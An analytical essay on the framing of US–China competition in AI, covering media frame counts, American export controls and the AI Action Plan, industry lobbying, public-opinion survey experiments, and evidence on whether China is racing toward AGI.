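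CSET also sorted the articles by purpose. Most used the race frame to explain the state of the world, while a growing share criticised it or used it to call for change. In the United States, the people most often associated with calls for change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. That fits Transformer's account of who was promoting the idea of a race.

In a later and larger count, *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources and checked the 125,567 that mentioned AI for four frames.

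| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between countries or companies | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| A world without work | 688 | 0.5% |
| An economic gold rush | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, but more than 95 per cent of the articles used none of them. Much of the coverage was plain financial reporting. A reader of the general press in 2020 would not have seen the race frame very often.

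Even the 1.3 per cent is a doubtful measure of talk about China. The search counted mentions of AI within about 20 characters of terms such as "arms race", "battle", "competition" or "strategic advantage", so it could have included a software company promising its customers a strategic advantage. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, was the biggest source of the competition frame, with 380 occurrences. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it supplied 30 per cent of the total. The count also ends two years before the release of ChatGPT, after which the argument about China became much more prominent in Washington.

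### Fear of a decisive advantage

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported that the United States was not ready to compete with China. It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. According to Transformer, which used a narrower count than Scharre, the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, well short of a fivefold increase. The commission got more of what it wanted on exports when, in October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

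Several people who prepared those controls had worked together at CSET or in the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at the commission, and before that had studied existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, at Oxford. After ChatGPT appeared, senior officials took up three ideas that were already common among people who worried about advanced AI:

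- AGI was a few years away at most.
- It would arrive suddenly.
- Whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The conclusion that America must reach AGI first depends on all three. If AGI were decades away, there would be no hurry. If it came gradually, a country a year behind could catch up. If the advantage did not last, coming second would be unpleasant but bearable.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, helped fund the institutions where these ideas circulated, including CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. People from CSET helped design the chip controls, but CSET's own researchers warned that a competitive narrative could undermine cooperation on AI safety.

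Some people who feared AI wanted their country to build it faster. If AGI is coming anyway and the first to build it will dominate everyone else, a careful democratic developer with a large lead can look like the safest outcome. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described an "entente" strategy in which allied countries would develop AI quickly and keep the best chips from their rivals. Authoritarian states would then have to either become liberal democracies in return for a share of the benefits or face a superior AI-equipped military. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the same year that "the free world's very survival is at stake".

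The game models showed that belief in a lasting prize can cancel the restraint that fear of an accident would otherwise favour. Many people in the AI safety movement both believed in the prize and feared an accident. They may have been right about the prize, but they presented it to officials along with the inevitability claim. A government that accepts both of those ideas has little reason to find out whether its rival would stop.

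### What "winning" came to mean

The Trump administration continued to describe AI development as a race but changed what counted as winning. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. But several of the new officials did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction.

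Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Phenomenal World (2025) describes the stack as including chips, data storage and AI models, and the administration's new priority was to export all of it. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 has the same aim. It opens by stating that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (quoted in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025), and proposes to remove regulatory barriers, approve data centres faster, buy more AI for the government and spread American technology abroad.

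The two meanings of winning lead to opposite policies. Selling advanced chips to China helps a rival if winning means being the first country with AGI, but helps America if winning means spreading its technology most widely. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America "wins" by sharing its technology. R Street's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* warns that other countries are pushing American companies out in favour of local suppliers, and partly blames poorly communicated export controls, which the Biden administration had treated as the main way to win.

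The older meaning, a race for capability rather than sales, is still in use. Trump has said that the United States must have the most powerful AI systems in the world. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was closer to the newer meaning when he wrote in the spring of 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation "set the global standard". AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* cautions against reading the Action Plan as a sign of a clear strategy, because factions in Washington were still fighting over each decision.

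A country can win back lost market share, so a contest over adoption has no natural end point. The case for extreme urgency ought therefore to be weaker under the new definition of the race than under the old one. Yet the Action Plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance, which is at least as strong as anything the Biden administration said in public. If the idea of a race can persist through such a large change in its goal, its appeal probably does not depend on any particular finding about China.

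### Sincere fear and commercial interest

One explanation is that those who promote the idea of a race benefit from it. *When the chips are down*, a 2026 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, traces how technology companies invoked a race with China to promote policies they wanted, including export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. The study examines advertisements, white papers, congressional testimony and lobbying campaigns, and compares what speakers said with what they stood to gain. The Transformer article, which one of the four wrote, draws largely on it.

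In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that the article cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to support every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

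Ó hÉigeartaigh has gone further elsewhere, concluding that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He also says that the race to AGI is really one between American companies, in a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He does not deny that China competes in AI. Whether he is right about its aims depends on evidence from China, not on who in Washington benefits from the story.

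A history of promoters can show who said what and who gained, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the promotion worked. Officials might have restricted chip exports without encouragement from industry, since China was an established military rival and its 2017 plan was public. Looking only at companies that invoked China and then won contracts also leaves out those that invoked China and won nothing, and those that won contracts without mentioning it. The people involved also have positions of their own. Ó hÉigeartaigh had been warning about race rhetoric since 2018, and Shakeel Hashim edits Transformer.

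Motives are even harder to establish. Financial interests are poor evidence of motive when sincere belief would lead to the same position. Anthropic wants strict chip controls, which hold back Chinese developers that compete with it. Nvidia opposes them, either because it would lose sales or because it sincerely thinks they help China build its own chips, and its public statements fit both explanations. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. He profits if people believe him, but he would also have chosen these investments if he sincerely believed what he wrote.

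Private conversations are better evidence of what people believe, because there is less of an audience to persuade. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes, they wrote that the officials were unusually blunt in private about not letting China get there first. This suggests that the officials meant it, but it is little evidence of what the executives who had been briefing them believed.

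Timing can also help distinguish sincere concern from self-interest. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, observed that leading AI companies had gone within two years from promising benefits for all humanity to describing a zero-sum contest. Changes in a company's statements about China point to sincere concern if they follow new facts about the country, and to self-interest if they come when a bill is introduced or a contract comes up.

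The most revealing test of why someone opposes American AI rules may be how they react to limits that would bind both countries. Someone who opposes the rules only because China would not follow them should be interested in rules that China did follow, unlike someone who simply dislikes regulation. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI rules. The head of the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, responded that lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. That looks more like dislike of regulation, though he could also have distrusted any promise from China.

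Prejudice may also play a part. McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* argues that the arms race narrative is deeply racialised and draws on the idea of a clash of civilisations. RAND's poll gives a little evidence that the fear of Chinese leadership in AI is not mainly about AI. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership more important, but they were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concludes that the worry comes from broader views of China. Those views need not be prejudiced, since people can have good reasons unrelated to AI for distrusting the Chinese government.

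A false belief can start a race whether or not the people who spread it are sincere, but their motives matter more when someone tries to correct it. Evidence that China is not building a feared technology may reassure a frightened official, while a lobbyist will respond to it by looking for another argument.

### The race as an argument against regulation

Companies and politicians have used the race frame most consistently against regulation. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security makes the case against meaningful rules nearly irresistible. At a Senate hearing in May 2025 called "Winning the AI Race", the advice was to out-innovate China and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In their submissions on the Action Plan, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake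 America by 2030, Anthropic pointed to China's work on AI with military uses, and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

The argument that rules would hand the lead to China was already familiar from the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies "AI nationalism" as one of the themes of those hearings. One speaker warned against adopting regulations that China had put in place. The speaker thereby conceded that China has rules of its own, which is hard to reconcile with the argument.

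California's SB 1047 would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians in 2024 that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed it that September, though not necessarily because of the argument about China. The head of the American Edge Project similarly said that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and let China surge ahead.

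In 2025 Congress considered stopping the states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1, so the case against regulation can be resisted even in a chamber where both parties talk about beating China. But later that month the Action Plan proposed to discourage state regulation by other means. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes China as an "all-purpose bogeyman" for opponents of slowing down.

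Still, rules can slow a country down. Tests take time, compliance takes engineers away from other work, and a company waiting for approval cannot sell its product. Sacks complained that Biden's order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". That objection would be sound in a prisoner's dilemma, and also in a stag hunt if China was likely to race regardless.

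How much a rule reduces the American lead in AI depends on what it delays. Suppose American laboratories are nine months ahead, and a law makes them test each new model for a month before release. If their engineers keep working on the next model during the tests, the lead in released models falls to eight months and stays there. If the law also stops work on the next model, they lose a month with every generation, and the whole lead after nine. A duty to test before release, as in SB 1047, is closer to the first case, and a cap on training is closer to the second. A patchwork of state laws could reduce the lead more than either if each state required its own tests, but that is a reason to have one national rule rather than none.

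Opponents of SB 1047 could make their case without showing that the bill would end America's lead in AI, as long as they made losing that lead sound so terrible that no delay was worth the risk.

### What the race frame does to public opinion

A survey experiment can test whether this kind of language changes minds by giving different texts to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one in 2018 and published it as part of a larger survey in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and matched them to a representative sample of 2,000 American adults, according to GovAI's *Appendix A*. The researchers registered their analysis in advance.

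Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. About a quarter of them read nothing more. The others each read one of three additional texts:

- **Nationalist.** America should invest much more to stay ahead, and a leaked official memo compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- **War risk.** The race could lead to catastrophic accidents, and Elon Musk calls competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
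- **Common humanity.** The race could lead to catastrophic accidents, and Stephen Hawking warns of the dangers but says researchers can create AI for the good of the world.

Respondents then gave their views on two statements: that America should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. The percentages below come from GovAI's *Appendix B*. The remaining respondents were neutral or did not know.

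| Added text | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The nationalist text did not increase support for military AI. Only the war-risk text had a clear effect, which GovAI reports as a 27 per cent fall in agreement with the first statement. The effect is smaller than this sounds, because 27 per cent is the relative fall in the average answer, from about 0.61 to about 0.45 on a scale from −2 to 2. In the table, agreement is three percentage points lower and disagreement is six points higher.

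It is unclear why only the war-risk text reduced support for military investment, since it and the common-humanity text describe the danger in identical words and differ only in the quotation at the end. Musk's mention of a world war may have made the difference, or the effect may be due to chance, since it was one clear result among six comparisons.

The experiment has a more serious limit as a test of the race frame because every participant read that an arms race was beginning, including those who read nothing else. It compares different reactions to a race, but cannot show how people would have answered if they had not read about one.

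In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39 per cent supported it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported that opinion shifted when the question supposed that another country was already building them. People would answer this way if they saw the situation as a stag hunt. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project. Transformer names the project and Schmidt among those who shaped the Biden administration's view of China.

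*Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States* describes an experiment that tested messages about the threat from China in general. The messages shifted Democrats' and Republicans' views on foreign policy in parallel, whoever delivered them. This may help explain why Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, called it an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries, including the United States and China, that varied the features of proposed AI rules rather than the description of a race. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation and international to national regulation.

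Polls seem to conflict on how much Americans care about leading in AI. In a RAND survey in spring 2025, 72 per cent of Americans rated the importance of their country's leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, which RAND took as strong support for the administration's position. A year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for America to lead, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not very or not at all important. But in April 2026, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most voters, when made to choose, wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

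Advocacy groups can find support for either side in polls. America's New Majority Project found that a plurality of Americans thought Chinese leadership in AI a greater danger than rapid development at home, and advised that the Chinese threat can reduce support for restrictions. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a survey commissioned by a coalition of artists who want protection from AI. These results are compatible, because someone can want their country to lead and still want its companies to test their products.

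Many Americans also seem to be wrong about which country is ahead. In the Pew poll, 36 per cent thought China was ahead in developing AI and 12 per cent thought the United States was, although by Scharre's estimate American laboratories are ahead. A mistaken belief that America is behind would make the race seem more urgent. But it has not made most voters willing to give up safety rules, so if the race frame has weakened American regulation, it has probably done so by persuading officials and legislators rather than the public.

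## What China is doing and whether American expectations changed it

American officials who wanted to reach AGI before China assumed that China was trying to reach it too. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported few signs of this. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought current methods were promising but probably inadequate. The leadership had not made AGI a national target, and nobody had found a state programme resembling the Manhattan Project. Since then, Chinese companies have become more ambitious and the government has published a new five-year plan, so the evidence needs another look.

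### What the Chinese state is paying for

China's main AI policy is the AI Plus (AI+) initiative, which aims to spread AI through manufacturing, science, health care, public administration and most other fields. Premier Li Qiang announced it in March 2024, and the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for it in August 2025. One target is 90 per cent adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes this as integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy, which would be more ambitious than the State Council's target.

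Officials describe the policy in practical terms. According to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, wants to prioritise AI uses in mining, aerial work and disaster response. More than 30 national pilot bases help companies test AI. The NDRC also says that AI's "penetration rate" in key industries has passed 80 per cent, but this figure is hard to interpret without a definition of penetration.

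China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) mentions AI 52 times by VandeHei's count, about five times as often as the previous plan, and has a chapter on computing power. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that NDRC officials present the wider use of AI as a new source of growth. China has good economic reasons to want this, since its population has shrunk four years in a row and domestic demand is weak.

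But the government also wants frontier research. *China Unveils Massive '15th Five-Year Plan' Strategy Targeting AI, Quantum Tech* (2026) reported in October that the science minister, Yin Hejun, had named AI and integrated circuits among the fields where the state would seek breakthroughs. His list included "AI scientist" platforms. American laboratories also want to automate research, and many people who work in them expect that to lead to superintelligence.

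Published plans cannot rule out an AGI project, because a government can automate its mines and build AGI at the same time, and it is unlikely to announce a secret programme in a five-year plan. Computing power is a better test because large data centres are hard to hide. China had 2,185 exaflops of "intelligent computing capacity" at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) This national total is spread across many hubs. A Manhattan Project for AGI would need to put a large share of it under one organisation, and there is no public sign that Beijing has done so.

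In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo (2025) points out that China's National Development and Reform Commission approves AI data centres and tracks national capacity. Triolo, who opposes the American chip controls, warned that either government might decide the race had come down to one or two companies and direct computing power to them.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that neither country has imposed the level of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, which is odd in a race for a decisive advantage.

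American companies are investing far more in AI than Chinese companies. In *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, March 2026), Kyle Chan contrasts the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending in pursuit of AGI with Chinese companies' focus on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. Bank of China promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in finance in January 2025, but that sum is spread over five years and covers the whole supply chain, including robotics.

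American export controls explain some of this gap, so it is not a measure of what China wants. A company that cannot buy enough advanced chips will spend less on data centres however much it wants AGI. Chan attributes the Chinese approach partly to government policy and partly to the constraints on the industry.

### What Chinese companies want

The evidence for racing is much stronger for Chinese companies than for the Chinese state. In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors at a closed meeting that he was devoted to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript discussed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026). Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has named AGI as its goal.

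Some Chinese developers also want AI that improves itself. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu, another leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, describes Chinese developers trying to catch up on recursive self-improvement after Anthropic said its Mythos model was getting closer to it.

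These statements deserve the same skepticism as those of American executives, who also have investors to impress. Liang's are the most convincing because he did not expect the public to hear them, but he was still talking to investors. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they are pursuing AGI without the belief in superintelligence that makes the race so urgent to Americans.

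Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Thompson that he was an outlier because he thought Chinese companies were more committed to AGI than most people believe. His view has become easier to defend during 2026. It also weakens the argument that China isn't racing because it has no Manhattan Project for AGI, since the American government has no such project either and American companies are racing without one. If private ambition is enough to put America in a race, then DeepSeek and Zhipu are evidence that China is in it too, although with less money and worse chips.

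### Domestic chips, copying and military AI

Three other activities often appear as proof that China is racing, and each has another plausible explanation.

China is trying to make its own advanced chips. In the congressional testimony *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) describes a "full-stack" approach that runs from chips to applications, but says the policymakers behind it are not aiming for AGI. A country that expected to use AI only in factories and hospitals would also want chips that a foreign government could not cut off. The chip programme therefore shows that China wants independence. It would also be a necessary step towards an AGI race, but it does not show that China wants one.

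Chinese developers also learn from American models, sometimes without permission. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this on a large scale. The House committee on competition with China titled the hearing at which Chan testified "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Copying shows that Chinese companies want to keep up, but it is weaker evidence of whether they could lead, since a company can copy only what someone else has already built.

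Military AI is the most relevant of the three to an arms race in Wallace's strict sense, though the least relevant to AGI. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, so the Chinese military was planning for AI well before the chip controls. China also has an industrial advantage, since the Chinese company DJI holds more than 70 per cent of the world drone market. In November 2026, after Trump and Xi met, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. They would have had little reason to discuss this if neither military had plans for AI.

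None of this requires AGI, since a drone can find a tank with a fairly small model. Triolo also claims that the Chinese companies building the most advanced models have little or no connection with the military. Outsiders would struggle to verify this, and even if true it would offer limited reassurance, because the army can download the same open models as everyone else.

### Mirror-imaging and the Chinese word for AGI

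Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival shares one's own goals and reasons. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson that Americans judge every development in AI by whether it brings AGI closer, while Xi Jinping sees AI as something that will improve a huge number of industries. An American who thinks AGI will decide the century can easily take any large Chinese investment in AI as a bid for AGI.

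VandeHei may have made this mistake. He lists as a certainty, accepted in both the United States and China, that whoever has the most powerful AI will win the coming decades economically and militarily. He cites no Chinese source for this, and the Chinese policies he describes are mostly about adoption and political control.

Translation adds to the problem. The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*, literally "general-use artificial intelligence". It can mean either AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that writes both letters and computer code. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to its risks. In English translation, this can look like a decision to pursue AGI. But the statement came five months after the release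 of ChatGPT, and it may have meant only that China needed to take systems like ChatGPT seriously.

Even those who clearly mean human-level AI may imagine it differently. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world. Many Americans expect a sudden intelligence explosion in software. Each country expects AGI to come from what it already has, factories in China and chips in America. Qian concludes that neither is well placed to recognise what the other is building.

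But a difference in vocabulary cannot explain away all the evidence. A company that wants a fully self-training model has a goal familiar to AI developers in San Francisco.

Chinese observers also misread America, or at least interpret it through their own fears. In September 2026, when Americans were arguing over whether to slow AI down, Chinese experts said that both sides wanted to contain China. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relayed their comments from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The comments are not official policy, but if Chinese leaders think the same way, American talk of restraint will not reassure them, because they will see it, like talk of racing, as an attempt to contain China.

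Mirror-imaging can also make a rival look safer than it is. Americans who fear losing control of AI may assume that Chinese leaders share this fear, but VandeHei thinks those leaders worry most about AI undermining the regime. China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that others could use AI for "cognitive warfare against China". A government with that fear has reason to control AI, but not necessarily to build it more slowly.

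### American controls and Chinese responses

The self-fulfilling claim also depends on whether American actions led China to do things it would not otherwise have done. The table lists the main steps in order.

| Date | American step | What China did next | Was China already heading that way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment | Enlarged its national chip fund in 2024 | Yes, since at least 2014 |
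| October 2023 | Tightened the limits on chip performance | Companies found ways to train models with less computing power | Partly |
| November 2024 | A congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI | No comparable state project came to light | Not applicable |
| December 2024 | Restricted more equipment and blacklisted more Chinese companies | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States a day later | No, though it already required licences |
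| January 2025 | OpenAI and partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan | Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan for AI | Probably |
| April 2025 | Banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip | Nothing clearly separate from the dispute over tariffs | Not applicable |
| July 2025 | Published the AI Action Plan and let H20 sales resume | Set targets for AI Plus and discouraged companies from buying the H20 | Yes for AI Plus, no for the H20 |
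| December 2025 | Agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 | Continued to promote domestic chips and computing | Yes |

The chip fund shows how hard it is to fill in the last column. China created the fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, already aimed to replace imported chips. A second phase of the fund raised about 204 billion yuan in 2019, and a third raised about 344 billion in 2024. If the fund had grown at the same rate from the second phase to the third as from the first to the second, the third would have raised about 300 billion. By this crude measure, China would have spent most of the money anyway, and American export controls can account for roughly the 15 per cent above that figure. Even the second phase may have been partly a response to America, which had moved against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and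 2019.

China also has older reasons for its AI policy. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places Chinese AI within a long tradition of using science for development and state-building. A government with that tradition would probably have wanted a strong AI industry whatever anyone in Washington said.

The export controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese companies more than that of the state. The state had wanted domestic chips for years, but Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy inferior ones while they could get Nvidia's. When the United States cut off the better chips, Huawei gained customers that Chinese industrial plans had failed to bring it. According to Triolo, Eric Schmidt, whose commission had asked for tighter controls, now accepts that they accelerated Chinese AI.

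The shortage of chips also encouraged Chinese companies to use them more efficiently. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the 2022 American export controls. Some of these efficiency gains would have happened without the controls, because any company likes to save money, but an American laboratory with plenty of chips had less need to pursue them.

The ban on three minerals is the clearest case of retaliation, because China announced it a day after the American restrictions and aimed it only at the United States. But it is evidence of a worsening trade conflict, not of a Chinese decision to race for AGI. Triolo also counts China's restrictions on rare earths among the harms caused by the chip controls. China announced the main restrictions on 4 April 2025, two days after Trump's worldwide tariffs and before the H20 ban, so the tariffs explain them better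 than the chip controls do.

Bank of China announced its trillion-yuan, five-year programme two days after Stargate was unveiled. The programme was probably not a reply, because a state bank is unlikely to have drawn it up that quickly, though the bank may have hurried the announcement. AI Plus was already more than a year old when the Trump administration published its Action Plan.

China kept pursuing self-sufficiency in chips after America relaxed the controls. Officials discouraged purchases of the H20, and the state continued to promote Chinese chips after Trump allowed sales of the H200. If Chinese policy were simply a response to American pressure, it should have eased when the pressure did. Two explanations fit these events. China's pursuit of self-sufficiency may never have depended on the controls, or the controls may have convinced Beijing that Washington could cut it off at any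 time, and relaxing them did not restore its trust. The second explanation would support the self-fulfilling claim, and it would mean that dropping a mistaken belief does not quickly undo its effects.

### Which links have evidence behind them

The first link, from belief to action, is better documented for later controls than for the original ones. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The government justified the October controls mainly by pointing to weapons and supercomputers. Some of the people who prepared the controls did worry about AGI, but ChatGPT was not released until November, so the excitement that followed it cannot have caused the controls. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke cite reports that the wish for a lead in AGI was part of the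 motive for Biden's controls as a whole, including the January 2025 rule on exports of AI chips to the rest of the world.

There is good evidence that these actions limited which chips Chinese companies could buy, provoked at least one direct retaliation and gave state media a grievance. Any estimate of how much they sped up China's domestic chip industry is an inference, since nobody can observe what China would have built without them.

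In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) found evidence that each side takes the other's response as proof that it was right. They compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek. A House committee took the company's success with weakened Nvidia chips as a sign that American export controls were leaking and should be strengthened. In an article, Xinhua treated the same success as proof that the controls could not hold China back and only forced its companies to innovate. Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, whose results then serve as evidence for the race. Their comparison is good evidence of how officials argued, but it cannot show that those arguments caused any particular restriction.

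There is no public evidence that China's leaders decided to pursue AGI because they think America is doing so, which is the most important link in the argument that the race is self-fulfilling. Critics of the race frame maintain that the leaders have made no such decision. Triolo wrote in 2025 that the arms race to AGI "now appears to be a self-fulfilling prophecy", but if China is not racing for AGI, the prophecy has not yet come true. The competition over chips is a better example of a self-fulfilling belief, although China also had its own reasons to compete there.

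The controls could also have weakened China's ability to race while strengthening its desire to. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. He and Schmidt can both be right. VandeHei reports a consensus that China's best models are about half a year behind America's, and that its chips are still much worse than Nvidia's. This doesn't establish how far behind the models would have been without the controls.

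### "The Most Dangerous Fiction" and the case against it

Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the fullest case against the belief that China is racing for superintelligence in his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. The "fiction" is this story about China, which he concludes American actors largely constructed. He still accepts, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, that AI may at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power.

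Rendall and colleagues largely agree with him about China but are more cautious about the future. They write that China does not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence and that only Washington seems to be promoting the story of such a race. If that story leads Beijing to compete, America could lose, the contest could cause nuclear war, or humans could lose control of AI altogether. They also doubt that the American government has consistently acted as if it were racing, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

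The claim about Washington holds for superintelligence but not for competition in general. Chinese officials also like to be ahead, though they measure it differently. In November 2026 the NDRC said that China led the world in the speed of AI development and the scale of its use (*China leads the world in AI development speed and scale of application*, People's Daily Online, 2026, in Japanese). After R1 came out, Xinhua celebrated China as leading with America following.

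Rendall and colleagues' prediction that American talk could push China into a race is the weaker part of their argument. They support it by citing Werner's 2024 essay, which also argued from plausibility. China's record since 2022 gives some reason to believe the prediction, because Beijing has responded to American export controls. But it has responded less visibly to American talk, and the congressional commission's call for an AGI Manhattan Project produced no known Chinese equivalent.

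The best reply to all of them is that China can be a serious competitor without intending to win. Chorzempa says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, which let American companies deal with the hard problems of alignment and security and expect to benefit from the solutions. A Chinese company half a year behind could reach AGI soon after an American one did, and the state could then give it whatever computing power and electricity the country had. VandeHei cites an estimate that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. On this view, the leadership's current aims matter less than how quickly it could change them. Even Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 urged America to race, wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party mobilised for AGI.

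Sheehan's opinion is also a problem for the critics. He thinks the two governments understand AI very differently, but he told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between them is real. He does doubt that superintelligence would give either government a decisive strategic advantage.

The reply gives America a good reason to watch China closely, but a weaker reason to hurry. If Chinese companies learn from American models, faster progress in America also speeds up progress in China. If American laboratories stopped for a year while Chinese ones continued at their present pace, the Chinese laboratories would catch up in about six months. They would then have to make their own discoveries, with worse chips and nobody ahead to learn from. America would still have lost its lead, but a forecast of Chinese progress has to take American speed into account.

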